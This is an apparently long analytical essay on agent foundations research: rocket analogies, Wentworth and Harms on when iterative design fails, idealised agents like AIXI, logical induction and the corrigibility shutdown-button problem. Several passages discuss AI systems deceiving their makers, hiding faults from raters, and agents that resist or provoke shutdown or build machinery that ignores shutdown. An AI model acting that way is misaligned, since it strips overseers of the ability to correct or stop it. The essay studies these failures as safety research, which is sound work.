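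$$v = \sqrt{gR} = \sqrt{9.8 \times 6{,}370{,}000} \approx 7{,}900 \text{ metres per second}$$

No ordinary cannon comes near this speed, and air would slow the ball. But satellites in low orbit travel only slightly slower, so the idealised answer is still a good approximation when the idealisations are dropped.

Beth also argues that precision makes it possible to find mistakes. When colleagues describe a complicated design in words and someone explains why it will miss the Moon, the colleagues answer that their rocket won't do that, and the design is too vague for anyone to prove them wrong. With a simplified mathematical model, one person can say what a design does in a given situation, another can show that it does something else, and the first can try to repair it. This is a good reason to use mathematics even without experiments, though it only helps find mistakes inside the model.

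The analogy illustrates MIRI's view of AI more than it supports it. Readers accept Beth's side because they know that Newton's theory is right and that it applies to rockets. Beth does not know this, and admits that the cannonball problem may not matter. *An extended rocket alignment analogy*, written at the AI company Conjecture, adds that Newtonian mechanics was useful for reaching the Moon but not sufficient, because engineers had many other problems to solve.

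Newton could also check his theory against the Moon, which is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as the ground is. If gravity weakens with the square of distance, the Moon should accelerate towards the Earth at 9.8/3,600, or about 0.0027 metres per second squared. The Moon's distance and orbital period give the same figure. Newton made this comparison using measurements that astronomers had already taken, which fits Altair's claim that the necessary facts may already be available. But it also shows how much the theory depended on an existing body in orbit. The nearest equivalents for a theory of agency are people and current AI models, which the anonymous commenter wants the theory to address.

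### Problems that trial and error would miss

Alfonso's plan to steer along the way is how most engineering works. People try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, argues that if this method works for AI, humanity will probably survive anyway, so people who want to reduce the risk of extinction should concentrate on the cases where it fails. It could fail because an AI system's abilities jump suddenly or because the system behaves well to deceive its makers. Wentworth thinks several ordinary failures are at least as likely.

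One difficulty is that people may train a system to hide its problems. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the error messages on a dashboard. The developers make the programs fail silently, so the dashboard shows fewer errors but customers are no better off. Wentworth believes that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's ratings of their output, has the same effect, because it corrects the faults raters notice and favours those they overlook.

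People may also fail to ask the right question. Someone might ask an AI system for a cheap fusion generator, build it and share the plans without asking whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. Other problems take too long to appear. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, but a laboratory test would have had to run for decades on a large scale to show that it harmed people. In other cases the aim is hard to measure. A campaigner can find out by trial and error which messages persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether electing Alice would help to create the kind of society Bob wants. Wentworth takes this last example from Christiano.

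These are good reasons not to rely on testing a product and waiting for complaints, but weaker reasons for doing without experiments in research. An experimenter who suspects that raters overlook errors can plant some and count how many the raters miss. Such experiments could turn Wentworth's claims about training into predictions. Wentworth also treats trial and error as either working or failing, when it might catch some problems and leave others for theory.

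Harms (2025), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, examines a case in between. Harms imagines an AI system of roughly human ability whose makers have trained it, imperfectly, to accept correction and shutdown. Specialists study its internal workings and set traps for it while its makers try to improve it step by step. Harms puts the chance of disaster at 25 per cent from a sudden jump in ability, 50 per cent from deception or hidden problems, and 70 per cent from confusion about what the makers want. If these dangers are independent, the chance of escaping all three is

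$$0.75 \times 0.50 \times 0.30 \approx 0.11$$

Harms offers the numbers only as thinking aloud and considers the attempt reckless. But Harms takes Wentworth to be predicting certain failure, and an 11 per cent chance is different from that.

Wentworth answered in the comments that training on behaviour rewards a system for appearing to search its own mind for bad intentions, not for doing so. Harms compared this to testing a student in algebra. The student could pass one test by cheating or memorising a few tricks, but each harder test passed is further evidence of understanding. Wentworth objected to the whole approach of measuring one thing as a sign of another that is harder to observe, arguing that in practice people usually misunderstand how the two are related and would often do better to ignore the measurement.

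If Wentworth is right, many experiments on trained systems are worth little. But people who misjudge how a measurement relates to its target can also misjudge how a mathematical model relates to a real system, and without observations they have fewer chances to notice the mistake. Connor Leahy, a founder of Conjecture, thinks people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without regular contact with reality.

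### The appeal to history

Defenders point to many ideas that people reached largely by thinking. The commenter aysja listed several in the LessWrong thread, including information theory, Einstein's thought experiments on relativity, and Erwin Schrödinger's prediction that hereditary material would be a crystal without a repeating pattern. Altair's examples include quantum computing, where much of the theory came before the machines.

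The anonymous commenter replied that people remember these ideas because they succeeded. Most pure mathematics will never have a practical use, and elegance is a poor guide to which parts will. The theories on aysja's list also became reliable only after scientists tested them, corrected their flaws and rejected rival ideas. In aysja's view, the same selection affects experiments, since most are also forgotten. A low success rate need not count against a method if its successes are valuable enough, and aysja credits this kind of thinking with a very large share of scientific progress. The commenter answered that a failed experiment at least rules something out, while a theorist who never tests a model can keep proving correct theorems about it even if it is the wrong model.

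Neither side has counted the failures, so the list of successes cannot show how often untested theory succeeds. The individual cases are more informative. Einstein was confident in general relativity before astronomers observed the bending of starlight in 1919, but he had already checked it against the orbit of Mercury. The first theorists of quantum computing relied on quantum mechanics, which physicists had been testing for decades, so their main bridging assumption already had strong support. Agent foundations has no comparably tested theory of how a learning algorithm gives rise to goals. Altair also cites cosmologists, who explained the origin of the universe without being able to intervene in it, but they could observe distant galaxies and radiation left over from the early universe.

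Altair's example of nuclear physics is closest to the problem with AI, because a serious mistake could have been disastrous. Physicists achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction in Chicago in December 1942, and Altair notes that they got it mostly right on the first try. But Enrico Fermi's team had already built a series of smaller piles of uranium and graphite that could not sustain a reaction. They measured how the number of neutrons fell with distance from a source, and used theory to calculate how large a self-sustaining pile would need to be.

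*Agent Foundations: Paradigmatizing in Math and Science* (2025), a post written in response to Altair, allows for the same approach. It argues that nobody can learn by trial and error from a superintelligence that has escaped control, so people must rely on deduction to get their models right. But if deduction can show that some aspect of a superintelligence must behave like something people can safely study, experiments on that thing become valuable. Fermi's team could calculate when a larger pile would behave differently from the small ones, but nobody can yet make the equivalent calculation for AI agents.

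## Whether the limiting case says anything about real agents

Theorists who study idealised agents extrapolate from an agent with unlimited time, memory or computing power to agents with limited resources. This is the reverse of what Fermi's team did when it extrapolated from small nuclear piles to a large one. Whether the theorists' extrapolation works depends on why they simplified and on how quickly real agents approach the ideal as they gain resources.

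### Kinds of idealisation

In 2007 the philosopher Michael Weisberg distinguished three ways in which scientists put known falsehoods into their models. In Galilean idealisation, they simplify a problem to make it solvable and expect to restore the complications later. Galileo worked out how bodies fall without air, and engineers add air resistance when they need the path of a real shell. In minimalist idealisation, scientists include only the factors that produce a phenomenon and leave the rest out permanently. Physicists explain why a magnet loses its magnetism above a certain temperature with the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that point up or down and affect only their neighbours. Adding more detail about iron would not improve the explanation. In multiple-models idealisation, scientists keep several models that contradict one another because each is good for a different purpose,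 as weather forecasters do.

Researchers who use Galilean idealisation promise to remove their simplifications later, so it is fair to ask them to do so. Someone who defends a minimalist model has to show instead that the missing details make no difference. Demski has described agent foundations in Galilean terms, as starting from idealised rationality and trying to "drag it down to Earth", while admitting that the description feels a bit fake. At present the field's tools look more like multiple-models idealisation, since reflective oracles and logical induction use different simplifications to deal with different problems.

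One contributor to the field doubts that its models are simplified pictures of our world. This contributor compares them to non-Euclidean geometry, because they describe a strange alternative world in which agents know their own source code and perfect predictors exist. Many features of real decisions have counterparts in that world. Others replied that Newtonian mechanics also begins with frictionless surfaces, and that one of the field's main goals is to stop relying on such assumptions.

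### A limit that comes with a rate

For some idealisations, mathematicians can calculate how far a limited agent falls short of the ideal. Hedge, an algorithm that Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire introduced in the 1990s, combines the advice of N experts over T rounds. It gives each expert a weight, starting at 1. In each round, each expert has a loss between 0 and 1, and Hedge's loss is the weighted average of those losses. The algorithm then multiplies each expert's weight by $e^{-\eta \ell}$, where ℓ is that expert's loss and η sets how sharply a loss reduces the weight. Regret is Hedge's total loss, L, minus the lowest total loss of any expert, L*.

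A short proof limits the regret. The weights add up to N at the start, and at the end they add up to at least $e^{-\eta L^*}$, the weight of the best expert. In a round where Hedge loses h, a standard inequality called Hoeffding's lemma shows that the new total is at most $e^{-\eta h + \eta^2/8}$ times the old one. Multiplying over all T rounds gives

$$e^{-\eta L^*} \le N e^{-\eta L + \eta^2 T/8}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad L - L^* \le \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}$$

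Setting η to √(8 ln N / T) minimises the right-hand side, which becomes √(T ln N / 2). With 10 experts and 10,000 rounds, the total regret is at most about 107, or 0.011 per round. With the same number of experts, the per-round bound is 0.107 for 100 rounds and 0.001 for a million.

The ideal agent here knows from the start which expert to follow, and the formula gives the most extra loss Hedge can incur by not knowing. The bridging assumptions are modest, requiring only that the losses stay between 0 and 1 and that the learner see all of them and follow the rule. The losses can come from any source, including an opponent who wants Hedge to fail. However, the guarantee compares Hedge only with the best expert available, so Hedge may perform terribly if all ten experts do.

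We can't infer anything about other idealisations from a good rate for one. Suppose there is an expert for each of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 bits. After 10,000 rounds the regret is still at most 0.19 per round, but a computer would have to update more weights than there are atoms in the observable universe. Solomonoff induction has the same difficulty. Logical induction can run on a computer, but its guarantees hold only in the limit, with no useful bound on how long it takes to get close.

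An ideal can also be useful as an upper bound on performance, even if no real system gets near it. In 1824 Sadi Carnot described a perfect heat engine, and physicists later showed that it turns a fraction 1 − T_c/T_h of its heat into work, where T_h and T_c are the absolute temperatures of its hot and cold sides. Between 100 and 20 degrees Celsius that is 21 per cent, so an engineer whose engine reaches 15 per cent knows it can gain at most about 6 percentage points. Genewein and colleagues want AIXI to serve as such a bound. But nobody can calculate AIXI's score on a realistic task, so nobody can say how far below it a given system is.

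### A limit that reverses the answer

Theorists often replace a long but finite future with an endless one because the mathematics is easier, but this changes the result in the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

Suppose they play forever and value each round at δ times the one before. Each cooperates until the other defects, and from then on always defects. A player who keeps cooperating gets 3 in every round, while one who defects now gets 5 once and 1 in every later round. Cooperation is the better choice if

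$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \ge 5 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad \delta \ge 0.5$$

Now suppose both players know that the game will last exactly 100 rounds. No rounds follow round 100, so both defect in it. Each can work this out in advance, so nothing they do in round 99 affects round 100, and they defect in round 99 as well. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, and it would also apply if the game lasted a million rounds.

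The discount factor δ can also stand for the probability of another round. If δ is 0.5, cooperation is possible even though the game lasts only two rounds on average. But perfect reasoners cannot cooperate in a game that both know will last exactly a million rounds. Cooperation depends on whether the players know which round will be last, and a model with an endless future leaves that out.

In 2012 the philosopher John Norton used a geometric example to show how a limiting case can mislead. As a ball of radius 1 stretches along one axis into an ever longer ellipsoid, the ratio of its surface area to its volume approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36. The infinitely long shape that these ellipsoids approach is a cylinder, whose ratio is 2. Using the cylinder's ratio for very long ellipsoids would give an answer about 15 per cent too low, however long they were.

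Restoring another human limitation can reverse the answer in the prisoner's dilemma again. In 1985 the game theorist Abraham Neyman considered players with limited memory, each a simple machine with at least two internal states but fewer states than there are rounds. A player would profit by cooperating until the last round and then defecting, but a machine with so few states cannot count that far. The latest it can first defect is the round before last. It then gets 5 + 1 = 6 from the last two rounds, no better than the 3 + 3 = 6 from cooperating, so cooperation throughout is stable. People in experiments also tend to cooperate for much of a game of known length and defect near the end. Assuming perfect reasoners would therefore have led to the wrong prediction for both people and simple machines.

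### Momentum or fitness

In these examples both the limit and the finite cases have exact definitions, so anyone can compare them. In 2018 Ngo questioned whether intelligence is like that. He coined the term "realism about rationality" for a mindset in which intelligence is more like momentum, which obeys exact equations, than like evolutionary fitness. Fitness is indispensable in biology, but no biologist can write a simple equation for an organism's fitness in terms of more basic traits. Ngo saw excellent reasons to expect that nobody ever will, because fitness depends on nearly everything about the organism and its surroundings.

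Someone with this mindset finds it natural to think there is one ideal decision theory, or that contradictory preferences are very bad even when they cause no identifiable harm. Ngo did not say that all such ideas were false. He was optimistic about describing most things mathematically but less optimistic about intelligent thought, because the known examples of it (people, animals and neural networks) are all messy.

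A conversation with a friend had prompted the essay. Ngo was willing to live with some contradictions in his moral preferences. The friend compared this to accepting that 51 is prime because it feels prime, and argued that such a contradiction would break Ngo's thinking if he had a vastly larger brain. Ngo answered that a much smarter agent might still be "weirdly modular", and that there may be no single correct way to scale a person up. If so, a theorist has no ideal version of the person to study.

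Kosoy objected that fitness is a poor example of something that resists mathematics. It is roughly the expected number of an organism's descendants, and biologists build exact theories on it. The AI researcher Daniel Filan mentioned one such result, the Price equation. When offspring resemble their parents, it says that the average of a trait z changes in one generation by

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}}$$

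where w is the number of offspring. Suppose half of a population of beetles weigh 2 grams and leave one offspring each, while the other half weigh 4 grams and leave three. The covariance is 1 and the average number of offspring is 2, so the average weight rises by 0.5 grams, from 3 to 3.5. The law is exact, although a biologist has to count the offspring because no theory predicts them from the beetle's anatomy.

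Ngo replied that one could likewise define intelligence as expected performance on many tasks, but that this only gives a way to measure it. He wanted a theory of how intelligence works, and thought that correct mathematical models of evolution "don't help you build better birds". Kosoy answered that such models might help build better evolutions. Kosoy thought the theory of intelligence should cover the whole range of possible minds, of which any particular mind is a messy example. Kosoy's analogy was that planetary physics is simpler than the coastline of Africa.

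Another commenter pointed out that algorithms do not get simpler as they get better. The schoolbook method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ steps, a more complicated method takes about n^2.8, and far more complicated ones take about n^2.4. Kosoy thought mathematicians might either find a simple best method and prove that nothing beats it, or prove that ever faster methods need ever longer descriptions. Either result would be an exact and useful theory of matrix multiplication. In the second case, though, there would be an endless series of better algorithms and no perfect one to study.

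Ngo took up a similar distinction in 2020, when he conceded that his essay had confused whether intelligence works in a lawlike way with whether it remains well defined in the limit, as people assume when they speak of perfect rationality. He noted that a perfectly fit organism would presumably live forever and have infinitely many children. Perfect fitness therefore makes little sense, even though fitness is a sound concept, and Darwin would probably not have discovered evolution by thinking about perfect fitness. Ngo suspected that perfect rationality is similar. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior gives this some support, since it shows that even AIXI's behaviour depends heavily on an arbitrary choice of starting weights.

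In reply to Ngo, Demski agreed that agent foundations may have put too much emphasis on the limit, but did not think the work depended on it. The field inherited perfect rationality from Bayesian decision theory and has been trying to break it down since. Logical induction, for instance, is about how a reasoner with limited computing power improves. Ngo answered that this approach will make little progress if the starting point is incoherent. He suspected that if AIXI is not worth studying, neither is AIXItl, Hutter's version with limits on time and program length. Demski agreed that AIXItl is the wrong way to make the theory more realistic but defended the starting point, because people already use probabilities and expected values to make real decisions. This is good evidence that the ideal is useful for simple gambles, but weaker evidence about agents that must also reason about themselves.

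### How exact a theory has to be

Demski also rejected the choice between momentum and fitness, placing rationality closer to fitness. Demski thought it was worth studying either way, just as biologists who saw similarities across the animal kingdom were right to want a theory of evolution, even though it would never be as exact as physics.

Shah doubted that a theory of that sort would help anyone build safe AI. People make complicated things by stacking abstractions, and each layer has to be reliable enough that those working above it can ignore it. A programmer who writes x + y in Python doesn't need to think about how the machine adds. Engineers needed the idea of a logic gate to build search engines, but nobody could explain a search engine in terms of logic gates alone. Shah thinks an abstraction can support such a stack only if its predictions are extremely precise. Less precise theories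 still help with things directly related to them. Evolution, for example, explains why overusing antibiotics makes them less effective, a conclusion only one step from the theory.

For Shah, the deciding question is whether a theory of rationality can be precise enough to build on repeatedly. Demski accepted this as a good statement of their disagreement. Shah guessed, with little confidence, that no such theory can be that precise and that real AI systems are at least two levels above the theories MIRI works on. The Price equation meets this standard of precision, because a theory's inputs can be messy as long as people can measure them well.

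Filan offered counterexamples, such as theories of management, which are far from exact but have produced advice that made firms in developing countries more productive. Shah replied that this is again only one level up. Filan also pointed out that engineers can design each layer to tolerate faults in the one below, just as computers keep working when some of their transistors fail. For example, if a design needs ten layers and each independently holds with probability 0.9, all ten hold with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. If each layer instead takes a majority vote among three independent parts, each of which works with probability 0.9, a layer holds with probability 0.972 and all ten hold with probability of about 0.75.

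The improvement depends on the parts failing independently. Transistors mostly do, but if a theory of agency is wrong about how trained systems form goals, every safeguard that relies on it is likely to fail at once. Engineers also need to know roughly how often a part fails before they can allow for it. Shah would be surprised if theories of embedded rationality ever came with error bounds tight enough to be useful, and noted that theories of how deep networks generalise mostly lack them. Hedge has such a bound, but in a much simpler setting.

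Demski's other reply drew on computer security, where a designer needs an argument for safety that rests on a few assumptions, each very likely to be true, rather than an exact model of every attacker. Shah answered that those assumptions have to be about the system somebody actually builds, and that an imprecise theory makes them hard even to state. Their disagreement is therefore about the bridging assumption. Demski's standard is easier to meet than Shah's because it requires confidence only in the few facts that the safety argument uses, but nobody has yet produced such an argument for a trained AI system.

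### Ngo's change of view

In a 2025 comment, Ngo wrote that he had changed his mind and now endorsed something very close to the realism he had once criticised, though he would have to reread his essay to say how close. When someone asked for a written explanation, he linked to the closest thing he had to one and to a discussion of how science differs from engineering.

In August 2026 he published a longer retrospective on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He had been fairly dismissive of agent foundations for his first five years in AI safety but had worked in it for the past two. He now considered it the only part of alignment research that consistently aims at deep scientific understanding. He argued that scientific theories sometimes apply far beyond the cases that inspired them, as a theory of superintelligence would have to. The main effects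 of engineering work on present systems, he thought, are hard to predict. He acknowledged that readers might suspect him of promoting his own field.

A commenter agreed with much of Ngo's criticism of other safety work but thought intelligence was probably too complicated for theories like those of physics. The commenter argued that any such theory would need absurd simplifications, and that studying human intelligence more closely seemed more obviously relevant. Ngo asked whether the commenter would have said the same about motion before Newton, life before Darwin or computation before Turing. He argued that the greatest theories compress the world more than almost anyone had thought possible, so people can't easily tell a messy subject from one they don't yet understand. He conceded that some fields remain hard to understand. Another participant added that hardly anyone has seriously tried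 to find a physics-like theory of intelligence, compared with the effort put into deep learning.

This is a good answer to part of Ngo's 2018 argument. If every subject looks messy before someone explains it, the messiness of brains and neural networks is only weak evidence that no simple theory exists, though it is not evidence that one does. A subject can also stay messy after it is explained. Biologists understand evolution very well and still cannot calculate an organism's fitness from its anatomy. Darwin's theory is simple but the fitness of a particular organism is not, so Ngo could use evolution as an example of mess in 2018 and of elegance in 2026 without contradicting himself. His new position is close to what Demski had told him in 2020. It does not answer Shah's objection, because a theory can be as elegant as Darwin's and still be of little use for designing a bird.

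In the retrospective, Ngo also complains that reinforcement learning theorists long concentrated on unrealistically simple problems because it was easier to prove things about them. Rif A. Saurous, a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology from 1997 to 2002, described a similar mistake in a comment that Ngo reproduces. Saurous's group had drawn its intuitions from problems with few dimensions, where a curve flexible enough to pass through every data point has to swing wildly between them. With many dimensions, the swings can occur where there are no data and do little harm. The group also preferred methods with better theory and more or less dismissed neural networks, until faster hardware and other researchers' results showed this was wrong.

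Ngo bases his reversal mainly on the history of science and on a judgement about which kinds of research do harm. He cites no new theorem about how real agents approach an ideal one, and no experiment confirming such a theorem. He does cite leading agent foundations researchers, who he thinks would agree that success could produce a theory as powerful as expected utility. He thinks they see most clearly what a path to such a theory would look like, but they are also the people most likely to have entered the field because they believed in it. Another early contributor, whose work led to one of the results Ngo praises, replied that agent foundations has little connection to the AI systems companies are now developing and is "only" an extremely enjoyable field of mathematics and philosophy.

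Ngo is looking for a theory in which large agents consist of smaller ones that cooperate, at every scale from parts of a mind to whole companies. This suggests that he has not returned to studying the perfect agent. One critic reads him as holding that the smallest agents are rough rules of thumb, so nothing like AIXI appears at any level. If that reading is right, Ngo now expects intelligence to follow laws but still doubts that anyone will find them by studying the limiting case.

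## How proof, counterexample and agreement of definitions constrain theory

Theorists who run no experiments can still discover that they were wrong. Someone may prove that an ideal agent lacks a property its inventor expected, or find that a design breaks a rule its designers set. Theorists can also gain confidence in an idea without experiments, for example when one simple condition turns out to imply many others.

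### How AIXI lost its claim to be optimal

Hutter helped to refute his own suggestion that AIXI was optimal in stronger senses than anyone had proved. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) examined the choice of universal Turing machine, which matters little in Solomonoff induction. A program's length, and therefore its weight, depends on the machine that runs it, much as the length of ordinary code depends on the programming language. But a translator of fixed length can convert programs for one machine into programs for another, so changing the machine changes the bound on the number of wrong predictions only by a constant.

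AIXI's prior depends on the choice of a universal Turing machine, and a bad choice can provably give it a dogmatic prior, under which AIXI is nearly certain that departing from some computable policy, such as always pulling the same lever, will end all reward. Following the policy cannot correct this belief, because the agent sees exactly what it would see in a normal world until it departs from the policy.

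Scale the rewards so that the best possible future is worth 1 and the worst is worth 0, and give the normal world ε times the weight of the threatening one. The agent then believes in the normal world with probability ε/(1 + ε), and departing from the policy pays nothing in the other world, so

$$V(\text{depart}) \le \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon} < \varepsilon$$

The agent sticks to the policy whenever it expects more than ε from doing so. With ε = 0.01, it would keep pulling a lever worth 0.02 even if another lever would actually give the highest reward forever. In a task that rewards each correctly predicted bit, such a prior can hold AIXI to a policy that gets only a third of the bits right, fewer than the half expected from tossing a coin.

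Legg and Hutter's 2007 intelligence measure has the same weakness. For any version of AIXI, some choice of machine gives it a score close to 0 while other agents score close to 1. There is also a machine on which doing nothing gets almost the highest possible score.

Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. That theorem is still true, but Leike and Hutter later proved that every policy is Pareto optimal when the environments include all the computable ones. Given a policy and a rival, they construct an environment that always rewards the policy and never rewards the rival after the two first act differently. The 2002 theorem therefore does not distinguish AIXI from an agent that does nothing. Leike and Hutter concluded that "no nontrivial and non-subjective optimality results for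 AIXI remain".

One possible repair is to allow only natural machines, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural". In the example with ε = 0.01, the bad machine needs only 7 extra bits to imitate an ordinary one, so it is not obviously strange. Judging machines by how easily they imitate a reference machine also requires choosing the reference.

Another repair is to make the agent explore more. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* recommends Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its beliefs and acts for a while as if it were true. Leike and Hutter discuss an agent called BayesExp, whose average performance approaches the best achievable from its current situation, whichever machine one uses. But an agent can meet that standard by entering a trap where its actions no longer matter, and BayesExp has to take actions that it expects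 to turn out very badly. Limiting the agent's computing time does not help either. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a prior that prevents AIXItl, the version with such limits, from taking any action.

The theorem shows that bad starting weights exist, not that AIXI would behave badly on an ordinary machine. Hutter had to give up a claim about AIXI but could keep the model. He and Leike still thought AIXI might serve as a gold standard for AI, but only relative to a choice of machine.

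### A shutdown button that fails its authors' conditions

Researchers can also write down what a design must do before they test it mathematically. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. They studied a small case, an agent with a shutdown button. The agent acts once, sees whether the programmers have pressed the button, and acts again. The programmers have a utility function for normal work, U_N, which may contain mistakes, and another that rewards shutting down, U_S. They want to combine these into one function U that meets five conditions:

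1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to cause the press.
4. It builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise it maximises U_N.

A fixed reward for shutting down does not work. If normal work is worth 10 and shutdown is worth 2, the agent gains by keeping people away from the shutdown button, but if shutdown is worth 20, it gains by alarming them into pressing it.

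Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had suggested a way around this. He imagined a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI system that misbehaves. A capable system would try to take control of the explosives or the guard, but it would have no reason to do so if it did not care whether they went off. Soares and colleagues, who included Armstrong, wrote a version of this for the button:

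$$U = \begin{cases} U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button} \\ U_S + f(a_1) & \text{if somebody does} \end{cases}$$

$$f(a_1) = E[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a_1] - E[U_S \mid \text{press};\, a_1]$$

Here a₁ is the agent's first action. The correction f subtracts the utility the agent expects from shutting down and adds the utility it would have expected from carrying on. Whatever the agent does first, it then expects the same utility whether or not the button is pressed.

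They proved that this agent shuts down on command and will not give up any amount of U_N merely to change the chance of a press. Until a press comes, it acts like a U_N maximiser that is certain nobody will press the button. But this certainty makes it fail condition 4. Suppose it is writing software for heavy machinery, and a version that obeys shutdown commands costs slightly more effort:

| | Machinery obeys shutdown | Machinery ignores shutdown |
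|---|---|---|
| U_N, if nobody presses | 99.9 | 100 |
| U_S, if somebody presses | 0 | −1,000 |
| Correction f | 99.9 | 1,100 |
| Total, if somebody presses | 99.9 | 100 |

The correction fully compensates the agent for the damage that the runaway machinery would do. The agent therefore chooses the dangerous version to save 0.1, no matter how great the damage.

Another fault appears when the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Just watching the toss has an expected utility of 5. The agent could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected utility given no press is 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, which breaks condition 3. It acts as though arranging for the button to be pressed after tails could prevent tails. For similar reasons, it would remove a mechanism that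 pressed the button after good luck, which breaks condition 2.

Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about counterfactuals might fix the second fault. They were less hopeful about the first, because an agent that behaves exactly like a U_N maximiser before the button is pressed will not use any resources to preserve its ability to shut down. Conditions 4 and 5 therefore conflict, at least on a strict reading of condition 5.

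*Corrigibility* sets a demanding test of five conditions and reports that its own proposal fails. However, the conditions came from intuition, and the paper acknowledges uncertainty about what corrigible behaviour involves. A design that met all five could still be unsafe if the list left something out. The failure of one formula also does not show that every formula fails, and the paper says that a successful theory would probably look nothing like its own.

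### Many properties from one condition

A theorist has better evidence for a definition when properties that other people wanted follow from it without special effort. The best example in agent foundations is logical induction. Standard probability theory demands logical omniscience. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, replaced this demand with a weaker one, which they explain as a stock market:

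1. Each day the reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for mathematical sentences. The price is the probability it gives to the sentence, and a share in a true sentence is worth $1.
2. A separate and slower process publishes proved theorems, adding to the list over time.
3. Traders are programs that look at the prices and decide how many shares to buy or sell. Their computing time on day n may grow no faster than some fixed power of n, and their orders must vary continuously with the prices.
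4. Each day, one values a trader's holdings in every way of assigning true and false that the published theorems have not yet ruled out. A trader exploits the market if these valuations never fall below some fixed amount but rise without limit.
5. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader exploits it.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If a proof appears on day 10, the trader never has more than $5 at risk, and by day 1,000 it has spent $500 on shares worth $1,000. Its gains have no limit, so it exploits the market. A trader can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. If "A or B" is a theorem, A costs 20 cents and B costs 30 cents, then ten shares of each cost $5 and must be worth at least $10.

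Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable logical inductor exists. Their algorithm gives each trader a limited budget, combines the traders into one firm, and finds prices at which the firm can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, so its total gain stays below $1. Such prices exist because the traders' orders vary continuously with prices. A trader that buys at one price and sells at a higher one must therefore do neither at some price in between. Without continuity, no price would work for the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents", since traders would all buy below 50 cents and all sell at or above it.

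Many properties can be proved by showing how a trader would profit if they failed. If the price of a sentence kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever, so every price must settle. If a theorem's price settled at 90 cents, a trader could gain 10 cents a share after the theorem was published, so the price must settle at $1. Similar arguments show that the final prices obey all the laws of probability.

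The reasoner also learns patterns before the proofs appear. Given a list of theorems that a program can write down quickly, it learns to assign the nth theorem a probability close to 1 by day n, even if the proof will take vastly longer to appear. The paper compares this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often stated correct results without proof. If no fast program can predict the distant digits of π, the reasoner learns to assign a probability of about 10 per cent to a particular distant digit being 7.

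Garrabrant and colleagues listed 17 properties that people had wanted from such a reasoner, some of them proposed in the 1950s and 1960s. They designed the algorithm to have only two, being computable and being hard to exploit, and proved that ten more followed. This is good evidence that they did not simply tailor the definition to the list. They concluded from the result that their criterion captures part of what it means to reason well under these limits, much as a similar argument supports Bayesian probability for reasoners without such limits.

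"Logical Induction" also shows that some of the desired properties are incompatible. Haim Gaifman proposed in 1964 that a reasoner's confidence in a general law should approach certainty as it sees all the examples of the law. No computable method can do this and also be fully consistent in the limit. The algorithm lacks two other properties on the list, running efficiently and choosing what to think about, which matter most to anyone who wants to use it.

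The criterion also does not constrain prices on any particular day, because changing a logical inductor's prices on a finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor. A reasoner could price "1 + 1 = 2" at zero for a billion days and still satisfy the criterion. No finite record of a real system's prices could therefore show that it fails the criterion, so the bare claim that it is a logical inductor is not falsifiable.

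Garrabrant and colleagues proved that no computable rule can give, for every theorem, a day after which its price stays within a chosen distance of $1. Such a rule would let us decide whether any given statement has a proof, which no algorithm can do. They call their algorithm's running time "abysmal" and offer the algorithm as a theoretical model, like Solomonoff induction, not as a practical tool.

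### What coherence theorems show

The trader criterion weakens an older argument, which philosophers call the money pump argument, that a rational agent should not have preferences that let someone drain its money. Suppose a traveller prefers Athens to Berlin, Berlin to Cairo, and Cairo to Athens, and will pay $10 to swap any ticket for one to a preferred city. The traveller starts with a ticket to Cairo and swaps it for Berlin, then Athens, then Cairo again. The traveller now has the same ticket as before and $30 less.

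A traveller who saw this coming could refuse the first swap. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, in *Money-Pump Arguments*, therefore requires such arguments to work on agents who know in advance which choices they will face. One that does has three steps:

- The traveller may buy a ticket to Berlin for $10 and stop.
- If they decline, they may take a free ticket to Cairo and stop.
- If they decline again, they may choose a free ticket to either Athens or Berlin.

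At the last step they would choose Athens. So at the step before, they are in effect choosing between Cairo and Athens, and they prefer Cairo. The choice at the start is therefore between Berlin for $10 and Cairo for nothing, and they pay for Berlin, which they could have had free. They could avoid this by resolving to wait for the free ticket to Berlin, but they would then have to take it even though they preferred Athens.

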